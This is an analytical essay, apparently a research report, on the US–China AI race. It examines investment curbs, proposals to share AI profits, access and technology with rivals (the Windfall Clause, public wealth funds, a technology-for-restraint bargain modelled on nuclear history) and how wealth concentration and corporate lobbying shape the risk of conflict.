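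The American and Chinese governments also both restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. The United States limits investment in certain Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies, though the rules that took effect in January 2025 exempted most publicly traded shares. In April 2026, Chinese regulators were reported to have told the AI start-ups Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies* reports that regulators also told ByteDance not to let American investors buy existing shares without approval.

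Americans can still buy shares in Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers, in New York. The shares are in a Cayman Islands company, which uses contracts instead of ownership to control the parts of the business that Chinese law closes to foreigners. In 2011 the American company Yahoo, then a large shareholder, disclosed that Alibaba had moved its payments business, Alipay, to a company controlled by Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma. Yahoo said it learned of the transfer only afterwards, while Ma said Chinese regulations made it necessary.

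China also controls what its own investors do abroad. Rules in force since June 2026 let the authorities review overseas investments that might affect national security, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). Before those rules took effect, Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. A Chinese state fund that wanted a large voting stake in Anthropic would probably need approval from both the Chinese and US governments, and in late 2026 neither seemed likely to give it.

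## Promising rivals a share of profits, access or technology

A government that won't let a rival buy into its AI companies could still promise that rival a share of what they produce. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the money AI earns, the use of AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips, data, training methods and skilled people. They write mainly about poorer countries, where a share of AI's gains could speed up growth. They warn that sharing with a competitor would be politically harder and riskier.

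The effect of a gift on a rivalry depends on whether it makes coming second less painful, how much more capable it makes the recipient, and whether the giver can take it back:

| What the leader shares | Does it make losing less painful? | Does it make the rival more capable? | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Only if payments are large and reliable | Only if the rival spends them on AI or arms | It can stop future payments |
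| Use of AI systems over the internet | Somewhat, but the rival becomes dependent | Somewhat | Yes, at once |
| Models to download | Yes, without dependence | Yes | No |
| Rented computing power | Somewhat, but the rival becomes dependent | Yes, unless the leader monitors its use | Yes, at once |
| Chips, training methods and trained staff | Yes | Yes, more than anything else | Hardly at all |

A leader wants to be able to stop sharing profits, access or technology if its rival cheats, but the rival wants benefits that the leader can't cut off. The benefits that are safest for the leader to offer therefore reassure the rival least.

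### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed plan for sharing profits asks companies to make the promise, not governments. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers sign a binding contract while their profits are still modest, agreeing to give away part of any extreme profits they make later. What a company owes depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest these rates as an illustration:

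| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when a forecast puts world output at $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

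When the proposal came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company earning enough to owe anything. By 2025 Apple would have barely qualified, with profits of about $133 billion in a world economy of about $117 trillion, but it would have owed only about $150 million.

The contract would cover a company's subsidiaries, so the company couldn't avoid paying by moving profits between them. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. Its payments would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would spend the money or pass it on.

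A company might sign the clause to please its staff and customers, or to make governments less likely to seize its profits. Signing costs little while a windfall looks improbable, but a company that expects one has much less reason to sign, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent. They also take seriously the worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, which could help a less public-spirited developer win. They suggest, for example, paying in shares instead of cash, so that a signatory could still raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on its profits. They concede that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it would distort competition however it was designed.

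For calming a rivalry between great powers, the clause has a simpler weakness, which is that very little of the money would reach the rival. These figures apply the illustrative rates and assume that the distributor pays everyone on Earth the same amount, so that China, with about 17% of the world's people, receives 17% of the payments:

| Company's profit, as a share of world output | Part of the profit it gives away | Part of the profit that reaches China |
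|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 7.4% |

In the race models, giving the loser a tenth of the prize hardly changed how carefully the most hostile rivals behaved. The clause would not give China that large a share even if one company's profits equalled half of world output. It could still do a lot for people who had lost their jobs to AI, which is closer to its purpose.

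The payments would also depend on the companies' home government, which would not have signed the agreement. If that government were at odds with China, it could forbid the companies to send money there, or tax the profits before the distributor received any.

### Who decides where the money goes

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause could even make a race worse. A promise to benefit humanity is vague, so Larks expects the winning company's managers to choose in practice how to spend the money.

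Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company whose profits are so large that the clause requires it to give away half of them. Without the clause he would receive 10% of the profits, but with it he would receive 5% and direct another 50% to causes he chose. Larks thinks that for someone with strong political interests, directing the money is roughly as good as owning it, so the clause makes winning more attractive. It also makes losing less attractive, because a rival executive whose savings are in index funds would normally gain a little from the winner's success, and the clause would take half of that gain and let a competitor spend it.

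Rates of 50% apply only to profits far larger than any company has earned. If profits equaled 2% of world output, the chief executive would direct 10% of them, and the temptation would be much smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues also sketch trusts that the developer would not control. When a commenter raised this, Larks replied that he knew of no company that had set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over who ran it.

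The same problem could arise between states. A government that decided which countries received the windfall could reward its friends and pressure everyone else. The clause would then add to the power that comes with winning, which would give the government's rival another reason not to lose.

Larks proposes that companies name their beneficiaries in advance. If every company named the same ones, it would matter much less which company won. His candidates include everyone in the world, all Americans, the US government and the investors in all the competing companies, though he thinks the last would probably break antitrust law. If American companies all named the US Treasury, their executives would have less reason to race one another, but Beijing would have as much reason as before to race them. To make it matter less which country won, companies in each country would have to name beneficiaries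 in the other.

Spreading ownership before anyone wins would serve the same purpose. People who already own part of every contender don't depend on the winner's generosity, and the winner's managers can't choose who the owners are. Dennis and colleagues mention a public version, in which a group of governments buys shares along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. A host government could still freeze those shares, as it could any foreign shareholding, but freezing a fund that pays a hundred countries would antagonize more governments than freezing one country's stake.

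### Public wealth funds that stop at the border

American politicians took up public ownership of AI in 2025 and 2026, but for the benefit of Americans. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. His administration has since announced 43 deals for company shares or rights to buy shares, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest AI-related stake is 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel.

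Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026. His bill would make leading AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The fund would pay out 5% a year, and a commission could use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought were bad for the country. Sanders modeled the plan on the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. The article adds that OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund.

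Trump was also interested. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying on 5 June that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing". When TIME later asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, while Anthropic had held no such talks. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may welcome a public shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

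None of these plans would pay foreigners. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Divided among everyone in the world, it would be about $43 each. Sanders's bill would reduce what foreigners receive now, because existing shareholders, including the state funds of Singapore and Qatar, would lose about half their claim on the profits. A fund like this would therefore widen the difference between winning and losing for other countries.

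OpenAI's earlier structure came closer to sharing profits across borders. It capped investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose mission was to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, leaving the non-profit with about a quarter of the company. The non-profit can spend money abroad, but no country has a right to any of it.

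Foreign aid suggests that governments may not keep promises to share AI income. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries gave more than that in 2023. Voters who object to giving that much to the world's poorest people would presumably object more to paying a military rival.

### Access, and what leaks out through it

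Access is cheaper to give than money, because an AI system can serve one more customer at little extra cost. When customers use the system over the internet, the provider can also filter its answers, watch for misuse, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A leading country could share many of AI's benefits without giving up its lead by offering a rival a model one or two generations old, or a specialised one for medicine or agriculture.

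The more a leader restricts the model it shares, though, the less a rival gains from giving up its own. Access also creates dependence that the provider can exploit. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading state might do this. It could impose new trade controls and then offer to relax them as a "benefit" in return for concessions. It could also share generously at first, wait until the recipient's hospitals and ministries rely on its systems, and then threaten to cut off access.

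A country with its own AI industry can withstand such a threat because it can switch to its own models. Agreeing to stop developing those models would remove that protection. A great power would therefore be wary of stopping in exchange for access to a rival's models, unless it could keep the models it was given.

American companies do not offer China even restricted access. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China off their lists of countries where people could use their main models. Some capability reaches Chinese developers anyway through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the original model's code or weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), but it can get some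 of the benefit of the research behind them.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks with the Americans, had defended it as standard practice. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

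The dispute matters for any plan to share access, because a provider can close an account but can't take back the answers it has already given. If distillation works as well as the US government believes, selling access to a model also gives the buyer some of the ability to build one. A rival that takes this ability without an agreement has no reason to feel grateful. In the race models, this is the worst combination, because the leader's margin shrinks while enmity stays as high as before.

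### Buying restraint with technology

A leader could also offer its rivals technology. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager analyse, the state that is behind stops pursuing the most powerful form of AI, and the leader gives it other discoveries in return.

In their model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge over many periods. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery has some chance of being the last step to "transformative AI", which ends the race. After that, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss in every period.

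Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader ever withholds a discovery, or the laggard does any research, both go back to acting as they would have without a deal. While the bargain lasts, the laggard gets free technology that the leader has already tested, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both states suffer fewer accidents.

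Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology works, because technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. With cash, the leader pulls further ahead every year, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens and the leader is willing to pay less. Eventually the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will want to start racing shortly before the payments end. A leader that foresees that response will stop paying sooner, and by repeating this reasoning the two sides can conclude that the deal is not worth starting.

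In some cases in the model, a cash deal is possible but a technology deal is not. Offering technology works where cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If transformative AI is only a few years away, as many AI developers expect, the case for offering technology is weaker.

The size of the gap also matters. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average, and one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The two states then respond as follows:

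| How far behind the laggard is | Will the laggard accept the deal? | Will the leader keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it has too good a chance of winning | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more discoveries | Yes | No, the laggard is no longer enough of a threat |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the gap between leader and laggard must be neither too small nor too large. Lowering the stakes doesn't help. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap, but the leader no longer minds a race enough to make concessions to avoid one.

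The effect appears only when ordinary AI is moderately valuable. If ordinary AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being promised anything. If it is very valuable, no agreement is possible, however far behind the laggard is, because each state has too much to gain by breaking it. This is a serious problem for applying the model to the United States and China, which already use AI throughout their economies and would not stop research for a distant prize. A real agreement would have to ban only the most dangerous research. Stafford and Trager think a partial ban could work, but their calculations don't cover one.

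In the model, a deal is still possible under secrecy, though in fewer cases. This holds both when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research and when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. In the second case, for example, the leader can hand over one piece of technology on a fixed schedule, and the laggard needs to check only that it arrives.

The bargain cannot protect the laggard once the leader has transformative AI. In the model, the leader then stops sharing technology, so the commitment problem returns. The laggard accepts certain defeat because it values years of free technology more than a small chance of victory.

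### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager model this bargain on the earlier one over nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a program to help other countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and research. The United States supplied reactors, fuel and training, and in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote peaceful uses and watch for military ones.

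The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange of help for restraint explicit. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to rules that would let five powers keep theirs. Some of the objectors could have built a bomb within a few years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up weapons. This fits the Goldilocks effect fairly well, since the objectors were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to offer them help, but not so close that they would refuse it.

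About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. But American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb, and some historians doubt that the treaty was ever a trade of technology for restraint. In the statistical evidence that Stafford and Trager cite, countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, while countries that joined the treaty were less likely to. So the help seems to have spread the ability to build bombs, even as the prospect of receiving it persuaded governments to promise not to build them.

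The best-known failure involved India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. Suppliers then began requiring recipients to accept non-proliferation rules first.

North Korea shows how a bargain can collapse with both sides feeling cheated. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

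The Soviet Union's help to China may be the most instructive case, because the two powers were becoming rivals. In 1957 Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own. It withdrew the offer in June 1959, as relations worsened. By then Soviet engineers had helped China build much of its nuclear industry. China named its bomb project "596", after the year and month of the withdrawal, and tested a weapon in October 1964. The Soviet Union had strengthened its rival and then made it more hostile by withdrawing the rest of the help.

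No great power has given up nuclear weapons in exchange for reactors. The closest proposal came in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually scrap its own bombs if every country accepted inspections first. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded mostly with countries that were not competing to lead the world, so it is better evidence for sharing AI with Brazil or South Korea than with China.

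### Sharing with the rival or with everyone else

Some advocates want the United States to offer its rivals, as well as its allies, benefits in exchange for restraint. China might receive money, monitored use of advanced models, or AI useful only for defence if it agreed to stop certain dangerous projects and not to steal American models.

Benefits that don't change the balance of power may be too small to persuade a rival to hold back much. To get China to stop building the most advanced systems, Washington would probably also have to share power, for example by giving China a say in how the United States trains and uses its own models, or military technology that China could keep whatever happened. This would be a much larger concession than any US president has proposed.

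Defence-only technology is the most attractive of these offers, because it could make a rival feel safer without enabling it to attack. Dennis and colleagues note, for example, that the United States already gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps satellites avoid collisions. AI that finds weaknesses in computer networks is harder to share safely, since an attacker can use the same discoveries.

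Sharing with third countries serves different aims. A country that has not yet entered the race to build the most advanced AI might agree to stay out in return for cheap access, and in race models, fewer competitors mean a lower risk of an accident. Sharing can also enlist third countries in enforcing safety rules, or simply make them richer. But it does not make losing less painful for the other great power, and may make it more painful. If the United States supplied AI to most of the world and excluded China, Chinese companies would lose markets and Chinese leaders would face a larger bloc.

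Dennis and colleagues discuss one such proposal, an AI version of Atoms for Peace. Members would commit to safe development and keep dangerous models from non-members. Its success in easing the rivalry would depend mainly on whether China could join on terms it might accept.

### What Washington and Beijing share now

Both governments promote their AI in third countries and guard it from each other. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that let close allies buy American AI chips freely, limited sales to most countries, and barred sales to China and other adversaries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before it took effect, and instead made deals with individual governments, including plans for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025, Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications.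 One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on rivals' technology.

These are mostly sales, and the gifts are small. In 2024 the United States and its partners pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries, less than 0.1% of the $350 billion that Sanders's fund would pay Americans each year.

China presents its offers as aid and as a fairer way of governing AI. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it promised to help poorer countries build AI infrastructure and to provide them with AI products and services. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Chinese companies, largely for commercial reasons, have published strong models that anyone can download, including their American competitors. The companies have probably shared more this way than their government has.

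In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover the use of AI through websites, apps or programming interfaces. China would therefore keep sharing access to its AI while gaining the power to withhold the technology needed to develop it. American policy similarly allows most of the world wide access to models but controls chips more tightly. It restricts chips further for China, and American companies also withhold their models from China.

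Both governments have kept the kinds of sharing that win customers and influence abroad, and restricted the kinds that would help a rival catch up. This is sensible for a government that cares about its lead, but neither has offered the other anything that would make coming second easier to accept. American sales of H200 chips to China are a partial exception, though the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds and asks for no restraint in return. The two countries could offer each other more without waiting for a treaty on superintelligence, for instance by exchanging tools that protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks. Such an exchange would be too small to affect who leads in AI, but it would give each side some evidence about whether the other keeps its promises.

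## How wealth concentrated inside a country affects the risks it takes abroad

A treaty to share AI's gains would pay countries, but individuals decide whether to race or attack, and they can gain or lose very differently from their country as a whole. A president who orders an attack will not fight in it, and an arms company can profit from a war that makes most people in its country poorer. If AI concentrates income and control among fewer people inside a country, the effect on its foreign policy depends partly on whether those people would gain or lose from a conflict.

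### Leaders who gain more than they risk

Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), model two countries that know each other's strength and can pay each other to keep the peace. A war costs each side a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's. The person who makes the decision, such as a monarch, a president or the median voter, owns a share of the country's wealth and would receive a share of anything it won. Political bias, B, is the share of the winnings divided by the share of the wealth. A leader who owns 1% of the country's wealth and would get 3% of the spoils has a bias of 3. With a probability p of winning, the leader wants war if

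B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > (C + (1 − p) × G) × (own wealth).

In one example, two countries each have 100 units of wealth and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. Each country can therefore expect to gain 20 units from a war and lose 30, so a leader who shares equally in the gains and losses keeps the peace. A leader attacks if their share of the gains is more than 1.5 times their share of the losses.

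An unbiased rival would pay up to 10 to prevent this war, its average loss from fighting. A leader with a bias of 2 would accept 5, and one with a bias of 3 would accept 10. A leader with a bias of 4 would want 12.5, which is more than the rival would pay, so no payment would prevent the war. If both leaders have a bias above 1.5, both want to fight and neither offers anything. Neither of Fearon's explanations for war applies here, since both sides know the odds and can keep their promises. Two unbiased leaders can always agree on a payment if the recipient can commit not to attack afterwards.

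Without that commitment, too large a payment can lead to war. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace, but a payment of 10 leads to war because it raises the recipient's chance of winning from about 50% to 75%. A shipment of AI chips could have the same effect.

In this model, a leader's wealth does not by itself make war more likely. Someone who owns 10% of the country and would receive 10% of the spoils has a bias of 1, the same as a citizen with an equally tiny share of each. The danger comes when one group receives the gains from war and another suffers the losses. The founder of an AI company whose data centres would be early targets may have a bias below 1, while a founder who sells AI to the armed forces may have a bias well above 1. Concentrated ownership of AI could therefore make a government more or less willing to go to war. Bias would be difficult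 to measure, because Jackson and Morelli also count glory, power and re-election among a leader's possible gains.

AI may matter more by making war cheaper. If drones replace soldiers, a government loses fewer citizens in a limited conflict, and a cyberattack may cost the attacker very little. With everything else in the first example unchanged, Jackson and Morelli's formulas give these results:

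| Wealth each side loses by fighting | Bias above which a leader wants war | Bias above which an unbiased rival cannot buy peace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | None: it always can |

When a war would do little damage, a slight bias in a leader is enough to cause it, and payments between the countries rarely prevent it. An all-out war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than 20% of their wealth, even if few soldiers took part. Leaders' biases should therefore matter most for sabotage and limited wars.

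Payments can also reward countries for choosing aggressive leaders. In the first example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased rival, so even citizens who do not want war benefit from a leader who does. But if the winner could take 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%, the same leader would demand almost 17, and the two countries would fight. Jackson and Morelli conclude that the possibility of payments may indirectly cause war when countries choose their leaders before they know what a war would be worth. That condition fits AI fairly well, and the race models leave out this drawback of benefit sharing.

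### Whether a few people can strike a deal more easily

A small group may be cheaper to pay off than a country. The leader with a bias of 4 wants 12.5 for his country, but if he receives 4% of its gains, a rival that could pay him directly would need to spend only 0.5. Jackson and Morelli do not model direct payments, but they expect that these would help without preventing every war. With AI, the payment might be a block of shares for a ruling family. This would work only while the family stayed in power and wanted money more than glory, and the country's other citizens would get nothing.

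In *Dyadic Conflict*, Krainin and Ramsay (2018) find that the potential for conflict depends on the types of government on both sides. They treat the prize that states bargain over as partly a public good and partly private income. A private bargain that suits two small elites may be impossible when one leader has to defend it to voters. A deal between elites may also be fragile. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends Jackson and Morelli's model over time, finds that war sometimes comes only after a long delay, so years of peace under a biased autocrat do not show that the bargain will last.

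### Leaders who need few supporters

Selectorate theory examines how many people a leader has to satisfy. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with a small coalition can reward each member with money, contracts or jobs, but a leader who needs millions of supporters cannot afford to do that and has to offer benefits that everyone shares, including success in war. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) argues that democratic leaders therefore add more resources to a war effort than autocrats do.

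Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, give a formula for this. A leader divides a budget among public goods, private rewards and the dispute, and the dispute receives the fraction

pW/(W + pW + pρ²).

Here W is the size of the winning coalition, p is the price of public goods, and ρ is the probability that a supporter keeps his place in the coalition. If p and ρ are both 1, a leader who needs the support of half the population spends 25% of the budget on the dispute. A leader who needs the support of a twentieth of the population spends less than 5% on the dispute and 91% on private rewards.

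In this model, an autocrat becomes more secure in office over time. He gradually replaces supporters he dislikes, and those who remain grow loyal because they expect to keep their privileges. He can then survive a defeat that would end a democratic leader's career. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the Suez crisis of 1956, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power after a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991. Using data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, Valenzuela Correa and Smith find that new autocrats and new democratic leaders are about equally unlikely to enter a dispute. Autocrats become more likely to enter one the longer they stay in office, while democratic leaders become slightly less likely.

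If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and most taxpayers, a leader might need support only from the people who ran the AI systems. Selectorate theory implies that such a leader could take risks abroad with less fear of losing office. He would also spend less on winning, which would make him a weaker opponent unless AI had made military strength very cheap. This is extrapolation, since every leader in the data needed human soldiers and officials.

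The evidence that coalition size is what matters is also weaker than it once seemed. Much of it came from a 2003 book by Bueno de Mesquita and others. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the book's statistical method attributed effects to coalition size that might come from democracy in general. When they controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or changed sign. Most of these concerned spending, growth and public services, so the finding does not directly refute the theory's claims about war.

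Valenzuela Correa and Smith compare democracies with other governments and do not measure coalitions directly, so their data do not settle the matter. If a few AI owners gained great influence over Washington while elections continued as before, the United States could still count as a democracy in the data.

### Hobson and the search for foreign profits

The English economist John Hobson made the best-known argument that inequality at home causes aggression abroad. In Hobson's *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), the argument runs as follows:

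1. Monopolies put enormous profits into the hands of a few industrialists.
2. They cannot spend it all, and ordinary people are too poor to buy everything that new factories at home could produce.
3. They therefore look for investments and customers abroad.
4. They use their political influence to make the government seize or protect those markets, and some also profit by lending to it and selling it arms.

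Hobson named John D. Rockefeller and J. P. Morgan among the men who needed American imperialism. He thought the pressure for imperialism would disappear if the public could afford to consume more. Lenin and other Marxists later used similar arguments to explain the First World War.

Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu (2017), in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to World War I*, find some support for Hobson's argument that inequality at home drove imperialism abroad. Before the war, the richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth. Britain's net foreign assets grew from 83% of its yearly output in 1870 to 181% in 1913, and most belonged to the rich. British investors earned nearly two percentage points a year more on foreign bonds than on British ones. Countries with more foreign assets also had larger armies and navies.

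Hauner and colleagues call these correlations suggestive, and their main test of the link with armies covers only six countries. Inequality was also high but fairly stable in most of the countries they studied, so it cannot easily explain why war came in 1914 rather than 1890. They do not think their model applies directly to geopolitics today.

Investors sent most of their money outside the dependent colonies, which counts against Hobson. The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Did inequality cause the First World War?*, notes that less than 20% of British foreign investment went to dependent colonies, and about 80% of French and German foreign investment went to Europe, the United States and Latin America. Russia, Japan and Italy expanded their empires while importing more capital than they exported, so they had no surplus savings to invest abroad. French and German banks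 shared loans to the Balkans and the Ottoman Empire even as their governments prepared to fight each other. Hauner and colleagues reply that investors also needed navies and alliances to protect trade routes and debts outside the colonies. This reply saves part of Hobson's argument, but it defines imperialism so broadly that the argument becomes hard to test.

*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (Davis and Huttenback, 1987) examines who paid for the British Empire and who profited. Returns on imperial investments were not especially high, which undermines Hobson's claim that empire was a rich outlet for capital. But Davis and Huttenback describe the empire as a transfer from middle-class taxpayers to the elites who owned its businesses. This fits Jackson and Morelli's model, in which a policy that costs the country more than it earns can still benefit the people who decide on it.

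An AI version of Hobson's theory would require AI companies to have more profit than they could invest at home. But in late 2026 they were still raising money, including $81 billion from Anthropic's share offering. Hobson's observation that some industrialists profit from selling to the government fits better, because AI companies already do.

Owners with property and customers abroad also have reasons to avoid war. *Appeasing Bankers* (Kirshner, 2008) finds that financiers consistently favour caution, because war threatens the economic stability they depend on. British bankers did not support their ally Margaret Thatcher even during the Falklands crisis. AI owners whose fortunes depend on factories in Taiwan and customers in many countries may be similarly cautious. But bankers could not stop the First World War, and an AI company with large defence contracts has more to gain from international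 tension than a bank does.

### Companies and the race with China

American companies have used rivalry with China as an argument for policies that benefit them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies like facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

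The advertisement, the testimony and the contracts are on record, but it is an inference that the lobbying produced the contracts or made American policy more hostile to China than it would otherwise have been. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and Transformer accepts that some executives sincerely share those worries. It also traces part of the Biden administration's thinking to research groups concerned about catastrophic risk, some of which received money from Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

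AI companies and investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It said it would oppose policies that help China overtake the United States in AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

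AI companies direct most of their political spending at domestic regulation, and competition with China is one of the arguments they use. This spending could still affect the AI race with China, because rules that require safety tests also limit how fast companies can develop AI. But the companies disagree about those rules, so they spend money both for and against them.

Nvidia has used the same rivalry to argue for openness. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American chip controls a failure. He argued that they helped Chinese chipmakers, and that the United States would do better if developers worldwide, including those in China, built on American technology. Nvidia had an obvious financial interest in looser controls, since the ban on its H20 chip had just cost it $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government later allowed sales of the H20 and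 then the H200. Anthropic, which does not sell its models in China, wants tighter controls.

A company's position on China often matches where it earns its money. If American AI companies had more Chinese customers, more of these companies would probably lobby for stable relations. This extends the old argument that trade restrains war and shares its weakness, since governments may not listen to the companies. Export controls remove those customers, which shrinks the business lobby for restraint.

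### How rivalry makes a few companies larger

Rivalry between great powers may also increase economic concentration. A government that fears losing a race has reasons to give contracts to its strongest companies and to avoid breaking them up. A photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes from his 2018 Senate appearance shows that, if senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

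The largest companies receive much of the government support. During the Second World War, 100 companies received about two-thirds of the US government's main military contracts by value. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China named a "national team" of AI companies in 2017, giving Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek each a field to lead. In 2024, it created a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to develop its chip industry.

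These cases show that governments in a rivalry support large companies, but not how much this support concentrates an industry. Training advanced models is so expensive that only a few companies could afford it even without a rivalry. Rivalry also does not always protect the biggest firms. In 2021, during its technological contest with the United States, China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. The American defence industry became much more concentrated after the Cold War, when falling budgets led the Pentagon to encourage mergers and the number of leading aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5.

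Rivalry and concentration could still reinforce each other. A government might give a few companies more contracts because it fears China, and those companies might then spend some of the profits on persuading it that China remains a threat. Companies have received such contracts and made such arguments, but nobody has measured how strongly one leads to the other.

### What redistribution at home could change

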